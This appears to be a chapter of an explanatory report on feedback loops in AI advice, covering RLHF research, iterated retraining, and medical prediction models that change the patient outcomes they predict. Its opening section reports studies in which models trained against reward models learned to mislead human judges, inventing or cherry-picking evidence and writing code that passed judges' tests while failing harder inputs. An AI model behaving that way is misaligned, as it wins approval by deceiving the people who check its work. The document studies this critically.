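With a reward model, the adviser can affect the judgements it learns from in another way. Even if raters judge every answer conscientiously, training can move the adviser towards answers with mistakes the raters don't notice.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models of the time. In one task, a Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained the model against a reward model, then had 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judge answers from before and after training. The judges could consult the passage but had only three minutes. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check whether a program was correct.

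After the models were trained, judges approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of their answers about passages and 14 points more of their programs, but the models were hardly more accurate. The share of judges who accepted a wrong answer about a passage rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general preferences. Judges also reported that the trained model had invented or cherry-picked evidence. Some of the programs the trained models wrote passed all of the judges' tests but failed on harder inputs.

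A later replication casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the model had received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. The first author of the original study told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids for checking an argument that the reward model lacked.

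They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages and using the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages, the new model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so Llama 3.1 or its new prompting may explain part of the difference.

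The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human judges. It does not contradict Wen and colleagues' finding that people accepted more wrong answers from their trained models. It does undermine the claim that ordinary training produces such models, at least when the reward model has the information needed to identify a correct answer.

A reward model for medical advice may lack that information even if nobody has shortened anything. If the right rehabilitation programme depends on how a patient's knee moves during an examination, and the written description leaves this out, neither the physicians nor the reward model can tell a good recommendation from one that merely sounds good. Training would then reward the adviser more for being persuasive than for being right. The medical case is an analogy, since the experiments did not include a medical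 task.

### Four rounds with a rater who never changes

When an adviser exploits its reward model, developers often collect new ratings of its latest answers and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how well this works over four rounds. Over-optimisation means the adviser's score from the reward model keeps rising while its score from the real raters stalls or falls.

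Wolf and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters. In each round, a much smaller language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a small reward model on these choices and then optimised the language model against it. Scoring the final answers with the gold model let them see when training against the small reward model had made the answers worse.

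They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next. The best was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restart the language model from its original version each time. Training only on the latest comparisons, or on a sample of constant size from all rounds, worked less well. Averaging the successive reward models did no better than using the latest one, although larger reward models narrowed the gap.

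In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once training had moved the language model far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the better methods kept the score positive at the same distance. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained under every method.

Language models that continued from the previous round's version often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. In one such set-up, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had newer data. New ratings can show that an answer is bad, but by then the language model's answers may vary so little that training has few better ones to reinforce. The hospital could avoid this by restarting its adviser from the original model each time it retrains, though it would have to repeat some of the training.

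The experiment depends on the gold model, which also limits how far its results apply to physicians. The gold model gives the same answer the same score in every round, whatever the language model has written before, so more comparisons can only bring the small reward model closer to a fixed target. But a physician who has read hundreds of recommendations from the hospital's adviser may have come to prefer its style or its usual choice of programme. Pooling such physicians' ratings could also bring the reward model into closer agreement with the raters, but both would then favour the adviser's style or usual choices.

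### Why the convergence theorem does not apply

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues describe their procedure as a case of performative prediction in which the reward model is the predictor. Changing its parameters $\phi$ changes how the language model writes, which changes the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ of answers that the next reward model has to score.

Kehrenberg and colleagues set out the standard theorem on when repeated retraining reaches a stable point. It has three conditions:

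- The loss is strongly convex, with constant $\gamma$. It curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so there is a single best model for any dataset.
- The loss is jointly smooth, with constant $L$. Small changes in the model or the data change its slope only slightly.
- The distribution map is $\epsilon$-sensitive. Moving the parameters by some distance moves the data by at most $\epsilon$ times that distance.

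If $\epsilon < \gamma/L$, retraining converges to a unique stable point, and the distance to that point shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. In the first section's graduation example, the predictions' distance from 40% halved each round.

Wolf and colleagues say the third condition generally fails, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. The best policy multiplies the starting odds of answer A over answer B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight from the first section. Wolf and colleagues used $\beta = 0.0001$. If the two answers are equally likely at first and A scores only 0.001 more than B, full optimisation makes A about 22,000 times as likely as B. If the next reward model scores B higher by 0.001, the odds reverse. Real training stops well before this extreme, but the data can still change far more than the reward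 model did.

The ordinary comparison loss also isn't strongly convex, because it depends only on the gaps between scores and so has no single best reward model. This doesn't affect how answers are ranked, and a developer can easily correct it by fixing one score at zero, but a neural network's loss also fails to curve upwards in many other directions.

The theorem's conditions guarantee convergence, but retraining may still converge when they fail, as the narrowing gap in Wolf and colleagues' experiment suggests. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) addresses the problem in training, with a penalty that targets how sensitive the reward model's parameters are to retraining.

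### Preferences that change with the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop the assumption that raters stay the same. In their model, users pick their favourite from several outputs, and the developer trains the next model on the favourites. Exposure to the new model's outputs then moves the users' preferences towards whatever it typically produces. With $p_t$ for the model's distribution of outputs and $w_t$ for the users' preferences,

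$$p_{t+1}(x)=(1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+\eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x), \qquad w_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,w_t+\alpha\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1}).$$

$H_t(x)$ is above 1 for outputs that users choose more often than average and below 1 for the rest. $\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$ describes the new model's average output, and $\alpha$ is how quickly preferences follow it. A share $\eta$ of the training data comes from users' choices, and the rest comes from reference data $p_{\text{ref}}$, which the model cannot change.

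If there are no reference data ($\eta = 1$), any output with a large enough initial advantage takes over completely. Each round of selection increases its share, and users come to like it more because they see it more. Suppose half of the knee recommendations are for the intensive programme, and each round of physicians' choices raises the odds of that recommendation by 10%. After about 48 rounds, 99% of the recommendations would be for the intensive programme, even if the physicians' taste never changed. This would happen sooner if their taste shifted towards what they see. Ordinary physiotherapy could take over in the same way if it started with the advantage, and neither result depends on which programme is better for patients.

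Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the process has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. They also trained image generators on ten categories of pictures, with simulated users. Without reference data, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds if the users initially preferred aeroplanes, and cats came to dominate if they initially preferred cats. When 90% of each training set was reference data with equal numbers from every category, the categories stayed close to equal in the output with either initial preference.

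The proof requires far more reference data than the experiment used. Its condition is $\eta(L_p+2L_w)<1$, where $\eta$ is the model's share of the training data, $L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau})$, $L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$ and $\tau$ measures how sharply users distinguish between outputs. Even if users chose almost at random, more than five sixths of the data would have to be reference data. With the experiment's value of $\tau = 5$, the condition allows the model to supply only about one training example in ten billion, but in the experiment it supplied one in ten. Wei and colleagues describe their constants as worst-case. The experiment suggests that much less reference data can be enough, but the theorem doesn't show why. In another run, which began with users who preferred aeroplanes, making half the data reference data kept the four categories the researchers wanted to protect between 5.9%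 and 7.7% after 20 rounds.

The experiment is also a weak test of changing preferences, because with $\alpha = 0.01$ the users' original preference still had about 82% of its weight after 20 rounds. Users who never changed their minds about aeroplanes would have pushed the generator in much the same direction. Wei and colleagues found that changing the rate at which preferences shifted altered the speed of the drift but did not prevent one category from taking over, which again suggests that repeated selection caused most of the drift.

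No experiment has yet followed physicians and their adviser through several rounds of retraining. The experiments in earlier sections found that suggestions shift judgements immediately. Which of these theories fits a hospital better depends on whether, and how quickly, months of exposure also change what physicians prefer when the adviser is switched off.

### How much fresh judgement the loop needs

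Both the theory and the image experiment depend on data that the model has not influenced. For the hospital, that means recommendations or ratings from physicians who have not seen the adviser's answer. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give a simple bound on how the amount matters. In each round, a developer adds $m$ new examples with human labels and $k$ with the current model's labels, then retrains on everything collected so far. If training adds at most $\delta$ to whatever bias is in the data, the model's bias can never differ from that of the original human labels by more than

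$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta,$$

however many rounds there are. With $\delta$ at 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points if half of the new labels come from people, and 20 points if only a tenth do.

The size of $\delta$ depends partly on how the model chooses an answer when it is uncertain. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset where two thirds are nurses. A model that always gives the likelier label will label them all as nurses, so the next dataset will contain too many nurses. A model that gives each label as often as it occurs in the data will roughly preserve the ratio. In their experiments with language models, toxicity and repetition grew much less over rounds of retraining when the model sampled its text than when it searched for the likeliest text. An adviser trained to maximise a reward score is more like the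 model that always gives the likelier label, so the hospital should expect a larger $\delta$.

Hardt's analysis gives some reason to hope that a small amount of independent information can be enough. In it, outcomes contain a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model. With suitable regularisation, retraining converges towards this signal even when the model's influence on the outcomes is stronger. Physicians' unassisted judgements could provide such a signal in the hospital's ratings, provided those judgements don't drift after months of working with the adviser.

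Taori and Hashimoto measure bias relative to the original human labels. If physicians who had never seen the adviser's recommendations sent too few frail patients to the intensive programme, adding more of their labels would keep the adviser making roughly the same mistake.

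## Hospital predictions that change the patient's outcome

Doctors use the predictions of the hospital's AI adviser to choose each patient's treatment, so the adviser also affects the recovery records. A model's accuracy can therefore rise because its predictions left patients worse off, or fall because they helped patients recover.

### Ordinary physiotherapy for the frailer half

Suppose the hospital treats 200 knee patients a year and has always sent all of them to the intensive programme. The share who recover well is 70% among the 100 fitter patients and 50% among the 100 frailer ones. A model trained on these records predicts each patient's chance of recovering well as the rate for their group. To save places, the hospital now reserves the programme for patients with a predicted chance above 60%. The frailer patients get ordinary physiotherapy instead, and only 30% of them recover well.

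| | Everyone in the programme | Only patients predicted above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Fitter patients who recover | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Frailer patients who recover | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Average recovery | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.604 | 0.70 |

Under the old policy, 120 patients recovered and 80 didn't, so the AUC is based on 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. The model ranks a pair correctly when the fitter patient recovered and the frailer one didn't, which happens in 70 × 50 = 3,500 pairs. Another 4,600 pairs count half because both patients had the same prediction, so the AUC is (3,500 + 2,300)/9,600 ≈ 0.604. Under the new policy, 4,900 of the 10,000 pairs are correct and 4,200 are tied, so the AUC is (4,900 + 2,100)/10,000 = 0.70.

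The model is the same in both years, and it is no better at predicting which of the frailer patients will recover. Its AUC rose because 20 fewer of the frailer patients recovered, which widened the gap in recovery rates between the groups. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would conclude that the model works better in practice than in testing.

### Harmful and self-fulfilling models

Van Amsterdam and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2025, work out when this happens. In their set-up, the treatment $T$, the outcome $Y$ and the patient's feature $X$ each have only two values, such as fitter and frailer for $X$. A model $f$ predicts the probability that $Y=1$. Before deployment, doctors followed a policy $\pi_0$ that treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose prediction is above a threshold $\lambda$:

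$$\pi_f(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x)>\lambda\\ 0 & \text{if } f(x)\le\lambda.\end{cases}$$

The two groups must fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so deployment changes the treatment of exactly one group. The mix of patients must stay the same.

A model is **harmful** for a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old one. With $p_0$ for probabilities before deployment and $p_f$ for probabilities after it, and with $Y=1$ as the better outcome, this means

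$$p_f(Y=1\mid X=x) < p_0(Y=1\mid X=x).$$

A model and its threshold are **self-fulfilling** if the AUC does not fall:

$$\mathrm{AUC}(\pi_f)\ \ge\ \mathrm{AUC}(\pi_0).$$

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' main result is that some models meet both definitions. They prove that the AUC can't fall if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, or leaves it unchanged, and that it must fall if treatment makes the outcome less likely in both. With two groups, the AUC rises whenever the outcome becomes more common in the group with the higher prediction or less common in the other group. When a helpful treatment is given to patients with good predictions, recovery rates can only move in those directions, whether the treatment is newly given to the fitter patients or newly withheld from the frailer ones.

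The proof does not depend on how well the model predicted historical outcomes. A model with a high AUC on old records, or even on another hospital's records, can be just as harmful as one with a low AUC.

The paper's table covers eight situations, which differ in whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whom doctors treated before deployment, and whether the AUC rose or fell. In all eight, doctors treat the patients with the higher predicted probability after deployment.

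| Predicted outcome | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises, deployment was | If the AUC falls, deployment was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (such as recovery) | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad (such as a heart attack) | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The knee hospital is in the top row. Fitter patients got the programme before and after, so the AUC could rise only because frailer patients did worse. If the hospital had given nobody the programme before, the same rise in AUC would mean fitter patients did better.

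When a treatment helps both groups, whether the AUC rises or falls after deployment depends only on whether the model predicts a good outcome or a bad one. Patients are worse off if deployment takes treatment away from a group and better off if it extends treatment to one. The type of outcome predicted is unrelated to this change in treatment, so patients can be worse off whether the AUC rises or falls.

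A hospital could use the table to look back at a model it had already deployed, but van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend using it to evaluate new ones. The table adds little for a hospital with good records, because anyone who knows the earlier policy can compare the frailer patients' recovery before and after deployment and see that it fell from 50% to 30%. Both the table and this comparison can mislead if something else changed in the meantime, such as the type of implant or the surgeons.

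### Why hospitals treat the patients with the best prospects

Doctors have reasons to withhold treatment from patients who are likely to do badly, even though the knee hospital's rule may look obviously misguided. The treatment may be scarce, or its side effects may seem too harsh for someone who has little to gain. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

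Their main illustration is an invented medical centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours because they live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have benefited and keeps treating those who don't. Patients with fast-growing tumours now die even sooner, which raises the model's AUC.

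Such cases don't require unusual treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the AUC before and after deployment for many combinations of group size, treatment effect and difference between groups. They found harmful self-fulfilling models at moderate settings, including some where the treatment helped both groups about equally. Some of these models gained more than 0.1 in AUC, so the knee hospital's gain of 0.096 is not extreme. Such models are easy to construct, but the calculations don't measure how often hospitals deploy them.

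### One AUC, opposite benefits

The ten-point fall in average recovery is relative to a hospital that treats everyone, which is the baseline van Amsterdam and colleagues use to define harm. It may not be the true effect of the advice, which depends on what the hospital would have done without the model. If the hospital had to give up half its places anyway, some patients would have lost the programme even without a prediction.

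To compare the model with other ways of sharing out 100 places, we need to know how often fitter patients recover without the programme. Suppose 65% of them recover with ordinary physiotherapy. The programme then adds only 5 percentage points to their recovery rate, compared with 20 for the frailer patients.

| Who gets the 100 places | Fitter patients who recover | Frailer patients who recover | Average recovery | AUC |
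|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitter patients (the model's rule) | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Half of each group, by lottery | 67.5% | 40% | 53.75% | 0.64 |
| Frailer patients | 65% | 50% | 57.5% | 0.58 |

The AUC ranks the three policies in exactly the wrong order. Compared with a lottery, the model lowers recovery by 3.75 points. The other 6.25 points of the ten-point drop come from the loss of places.

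Now suppose that only 40% of fitter patients recover without the programme, so they gain 30 points from it. A lottery would give an average recovery of 47.5%, and giving every place to frailer patients would give 45%. The model's rule still gives 50%, the best of the three. The hospital's records are identical in the two cases, because every fitter patient got the programme and 70% recovered. The AUC is therefore 0.70 whether the model's rule is the best or the worst of the three. Which it is depends on how many fitter patients would recover without the programme, and the hospital has never observed that.

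### Calibration before and after deployment

Calibration does reveal the change at the knee hospital. The model predicts that 50% of frailer patients will recover, but only 30% do. Researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, so a hospital that followed common practice might not check it.

They also prove a theorem about models that pass this test. Take a model that was calibrated on the historical data and whose use leads doctors to treat one group but not the other. With $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ now standing for a patient's outcome with and without the treatment, the model is still calibrated after deployment if and only if, for each group $x$,

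$$\pi_0(x)=\pi_f(x)\quad\text{or}\quad p(Y_1=1\mid X=x)=p(Y_0=1\mid X=x).$$

The model predicts a single recovery rate for each group of patients. If that prediction matched the group's actual rate both before and after deployment, the actual rate can't have changed. So either doctors treated the group as they had before, or the change in treatment made no difference to the recovery rate.

A model calibrated at both times can still be useful for treatment decisions, so Van Amsterdam and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that it is useless. The theorem shows that using such a model didn't change the outcome it predicts, but using the model may have changed costs or side effects that the hospital also cares about. If frailer patients had recovered at a rate of 50% with either kind of physiotherapy, the hospital could have saved 100 places a year without making anyone's recovery less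 likely. The invented cancer centre introduced its model to spare patients the side effects of a treatment that doesn't help them, which is also worthwhile.

When calibration fails, the size of the error can show how much a new policy changed outcomes. The knee hospital's model still predicts what happened under the old policy, so the gap between its prediction of 50% and the observed 30% equals the harm to frailer patients, provided nothing else changed. A hospital may have trouble detecting a smaller effect, because with 100 frailer patients a year, chance alone could easily account for a fall from 50% to 45%.

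### Retraining on the new outcomes

Many experts recommend updating a model once its performance declines. If the knee hospital retrains on last year's records, the new model predicts 70% for fitter patients and 30% for frailer ones. Both numbers are correct, so the model is calibrated again, and its AUC is 0.70. Since 30% is below the 60% threshold, the frailer patients still get ordinary physiotherapy, and the hospital has reached a stable point.

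The retrained model will also pass the theorem's test. The policy in its training data was already to withhold the programme from frailer patients, so deploying the model changes no one's treatment and it stays calibrated. The 20-point gap that revealed the harm is gone, although frailer patients are no better off.

Retraining can also make the decision harder to reverse. If the hospital found extra places and lowered the threshold to 40%, frailer patients would qualify for the programme again under the original model, which predicted 50% for them, but not under the retrained one.

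Intensive care doctors describe the same sequence, with more at stake, in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). In their hypothetical example, a model helps decide who is connected to an ECMO machine, which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies, as do others like them. When the model is retrained on data that include these deaths, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

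If ECMO technology improves in the meantime, the hospital won't notice, because no transplant patient can benefit from it. The example is hypothetical and van Amsterdam co-wrote it, so it is an application of the theory rather than independent support for it.

A hospital could give less weight to outcomes that the model may have influenced, rather than excluding them as Adam and colleagues did in their simulations. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a June 2026 article on AI judgements that treatment is pointless, suggests doing this in training, and also learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. The knee hospital has no such patients after deployment because the rule has no exceptions, so only records from before deployment would show how frailer patients do in the programme.

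### Predictions that prevent what they predict

A model can also look less accurate when its prediction leads to care that prevents the predicted outcome, as when follow-up care kept a patient out of hospital in the first section's example. Balcarcel and colleagues describe doctors responding to a warning of dangerously low blood pressure in a patient with sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to an infection. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep the patient's blood pressure up, so the warning looks like a false alarm.

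Suppose 200 of 1,000 intensive care patients have early signs of kidney trouble. Without extra treatment, half of these 200 develop a kidney injury, as do 5% of the other 800, for a total of 140 injuries. A model predicts these risks correctly and has an AUC of 0.80. Doctors then start giving extra treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and the share of the 200 who develop an injury falls to 10%. Total injuries drop from 140 to 60, but the model's AUC also drops, to 0.57.

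A manager who saw only the AUC might switch the model off, and the injuries would return. Retraining has much the same effect. The new model learns that patients with the early signs have a risk of only 10%, which is below the threshold, so it stops warning about them. Injuries rise back to 140, the next model learns to warn again, and the cycle repeats with no stable point, unlike at the knee hospital.

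In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect on a published hospital model. When the model flagged a patient whom doctors had not treated, the researchers changed the record to "treated" with a certain probability. If that patient had suffered the predicted outcome, they then erased the outcome with a second probability, as if the treatment had worked. The AUC fell further when the simulated doctors intervened more often and when they succeeded more often, although the model's ability to identify patients who needed help stayed the same.

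They also show that, under their assumptions, using the model doesn't change its negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who stay free of the outcome. The model affects care only through its alerts, so nothing changes for patients who don't trigger one. In the kidney example, the value stays at 95%. It could change at the knee hospital, where the patients with low predictions are the ones who lose treatment.

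### Simulations with 130,000 intensive care admissions

The best-known attempt to quantify these effects is a 2023 study by Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues. They used records of 130,000 critical care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston to simulate what would happen if doctors acted on models that predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports their results for three common ways hospitals use such models.

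In one scenario, a hospital deployed a model that predicted death and later retrained it. After being retrained once, the model had lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. The likely reason is that doctors had saved some of the patients the first model flagged. The records listed these patients as survivors, so the retrained model learned to associate signs of serious illness with survival and became worse at separating patients in danger from the rest.

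In another scenario, the hospital used a kidney injury model for a while and then built a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, even though no earlier model had predicted death. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one complication can also prevent the death that would have followed. The kidney model therefore changed the records on deaths. A developer who checked only for earlier versions of the same model would miss this effect.

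When the hospital introduced the two models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Doctors who act on one model's warning change the patient's condition, so the other model's prediction is out of date. New measurements would solve this, but collecting them can be expensive or impractical.

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction influenced, because most methods for correcting the problem need this information. According to HealthDay's (2023) summary of the finding, no method of updating the models always maintains their performance. Hospitals may still need to retrain, because patients and treatments also change for other reasons, which will make the original model outdated.

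In the simulations by Adam and colleagues described in the previous section, false alarms led to deaths, whereas here correct alarms led to patients surviving. Both corrupted the data for retraining, so a developer who sees a model deteriorate after retraining can't tell from that alone whether its alarms harmed patients or helped them.

Vaid's study used data from real patients but simulated the deployment, so the losses in specificity depend on the researchers' assumptions about how doctors respond to a prediction and how often the response works. The wide ranges suggest that the effect could be minor in one hospital and serious in another. Specificity also measures the quality of the retrained model, not the number of deaths. A hospital whose first model saved many lives could still be far better off than it was without a model, even if its second model was worse than the first.

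### Limits of the two-group theory

Real models use dozens of features and produce a range of predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave models with more than two groups and policies that don't use a threshold to future work. With a range of predictions, a treatment can widen the gap between some patients and narrow it between others, so the overall AUC may rise or fall.

The assumption that doctors previously treated everyone or no one is just as restrictive. Suppose that before adopting the model, the knee hospital gave the programme to half of each group by lottery, and 65% of fitter patients recovered under ordinary physiotherapy. When the model's rule replaces the lottery, recovery rises from 67.5% to 70% among fitter patients and falls from 40% to 30% among frailer ones. The AUC rises from 0.64 to 0.70, but the table of eight situations has no entry for a deployment that helps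 one group and harms the other. If fitter patients gained more from the programme than frailer ones, average recovery would rise too, though frailer patients would still be worse off.

Doctors also don't follow thresholds mechanically. If doctors at the knee hospital ignored the rule for half of the frailer patients, chosen at random, 40% of that group would recover instead of 30%. Researchers could then use the records to compare frailer patients with and without the programme. But doctors would probably make exceptions for patients who seemed especially likely to benefit or to recover, so a simple comparison would misestimate the programme's effect.

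These limits make it harder to infer benefit or harm from the AUC, because they remove the conditions the table depends on. They don't weaken the conclusion that good accuracy after deployment doesn't guarantee benefit, since one counterexample is enough to establish it. But the theory gives no estimate of how common harmful self-fulfilling models are.

Rules for medical AI only partly address how predictions change patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency provides for monitoring models after deployment, but mainly for predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how predictions and the resulting treatments might affect a model's later performance.

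### Deployed models whose accuracy fell

Hospitals have seen deployed models lose accuracy, but they usually lacked the data to find out why. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system that many American hospitals use, performed poorly in an outside evaluation by Wong and colleagues. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUC could partly reflect successful treatment of the patients the model flagged. The low AUC doesn't establish this, because a model that never worked well would also have one.

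Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation, none of which was retrained during the study. Calibration worsened in all four, often before any detectable change in discrimination. This is roughly what happened at the knee hospital, where predictions for the frailer patients became wrong while the AUC looked fine. However, the decline was more closely associated with missing inputs and delayed data than with changes in the patient population, which suggests ordinary technical causes. Kopanitsa did not measure whether patients fared better or worse, so the study can't show whether successful treatment caused any of the decline.

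Changes in the patient group can also make it hard to tell why a model's AUC fell. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a January 2026 study of a model that predicts death after surgery, found a modest but statistically significant fall in AUC. Clinicians had used the model's predictions in some cases and documented what they did in response, so they may have prevented some deaths. However, the original data included outpatients, but the new study covered only inpatients. Outpatients are generally at low risk and easy to rank below sicker patients, so leaving them out could lower the AUC by itself.

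*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) cites evidence that a sepsis system called TREWS reduced deaths in hospital and organ failure. The paper also uses TREWS to explain why monitoring is difficult. The system predicts the risk of septic shock under standard care, but once a patient receives antibiotics because of an alert, no one can observe what would have happened under standard care. Checking the model only on patients who received standard care avoids that problem, but doctors presumably had reasons not to treat those patients, so they may not be representative.

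*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible reasons a deployed model's performance might change: the treatment the model triggers, changes in how staff work, a different mix of patients, and a real decline in the model. Telling these apart requires a comparison group or a causal analysis, which a later section covers.

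### Life support after cardiac arrest

Researchers have studied the harmful pattern more closely in doctors' own predictions. When a patient remains unconscious after a cardiac arrest, doctors who see no realistic chance of recovery may withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and the death seems to confirm the prognosis. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a 2024 article, distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If the patient would have died anyway, the prophecy is of the second kind, but the hospital's records look the same in both cases.

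In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts what would have happened to patients who died if treatment had continued. From a registry of 2,391 comatose patients at a single US centre, they took all 1,431 who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts from a panel of 38 reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

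In 913 cases (63.8%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 227 (15.9%), all of them did. The 63.8% includes cases where only one expert gave an estimate that high, and a 1% chance is still very small. In 86% of cases, every expert put the chance below 10%. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

Some of these patients would probably have recovered, though probably few. The registry records all 1,431 as deaths, so a prediction model trained on it would overestimate how often their symptoms were fatal. If doctors then used the model to decide on life support, its predictions would look accurate for the same reason as before. Elmer and colleagues did not study such a model, and the experts' estimates are judgements rather than observed outcomes.

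Actual outcomes are available for patients whose doctors did not withdraw life support early. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and stayed on life support for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome.

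Some of the standard warning signs would have wrongly predicted a poor outcome for some of these 33 patients. In the first week, eye reflexes were absent in 5 of the 29 patients tested, and brain-wave recordings were highly abnormal in 2 of 19. But no patient with two or more warning signs within 14 days had a good outcome. This supports the current guidelines on combining several tests, and it suggests that many pessimistic prognoses are right for reasons other than the withdrawal of treatment.

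The study excluded 39 patients because doctors had withdrawn life support early. Their test results were at least as bad as those of patients with poor outcomes, so probably few of them would have recovered. But the remaining patients' doctors and families knew the test results and could have limited treatment after the first four weeks. The combined rule was tested on at most 33 patients with good outcomes, so it could still be wrong for up to about one in ten patients who would recover.

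## AI Consult in Kenya: expert ratings and patient outcomes

In two studies at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, researchers compared patients whose clinicians worked with an AI tool, AI Consult, to patients whose clinicians worked without it. Physicians also rated the clinicians' work in both studies, so the ratings can be compared with the patients' outcomes.

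### Green, yellow and red alerts

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. AI Consult runs inside the electronic record that the officer fills in. Whenever the officer finishes a field, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, along with a prompt that summarises Kenyan guidelines and gives example responses. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, but the officer still makes every decision. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

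In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a patient's blood test showed low haemoglobin and very small red cells, but the officer had entered only bacterial tonsillitis as a diagnosis. AI Consult flagged the anaemia, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia. A physician reading the record would immediately rate the revised version higher, but the patient would benefit only by getting and taking iron, which takes weeks to work.

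### Physicians' ratings of 5,666 visits

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study, a joint project of Penda and OpenAI. OpenAI paid for it and took part in the analysis. From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The paper counts 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. The difference probably comes from two swapped digits, since the paper gives one group as 20,589 visits and OpenAI's announcement gives it as 20,859.

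A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without meeting the patients. Each physician read the recorded history, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, and scored each part from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The physicians did not know which officers had the tool or that the study was about AI.

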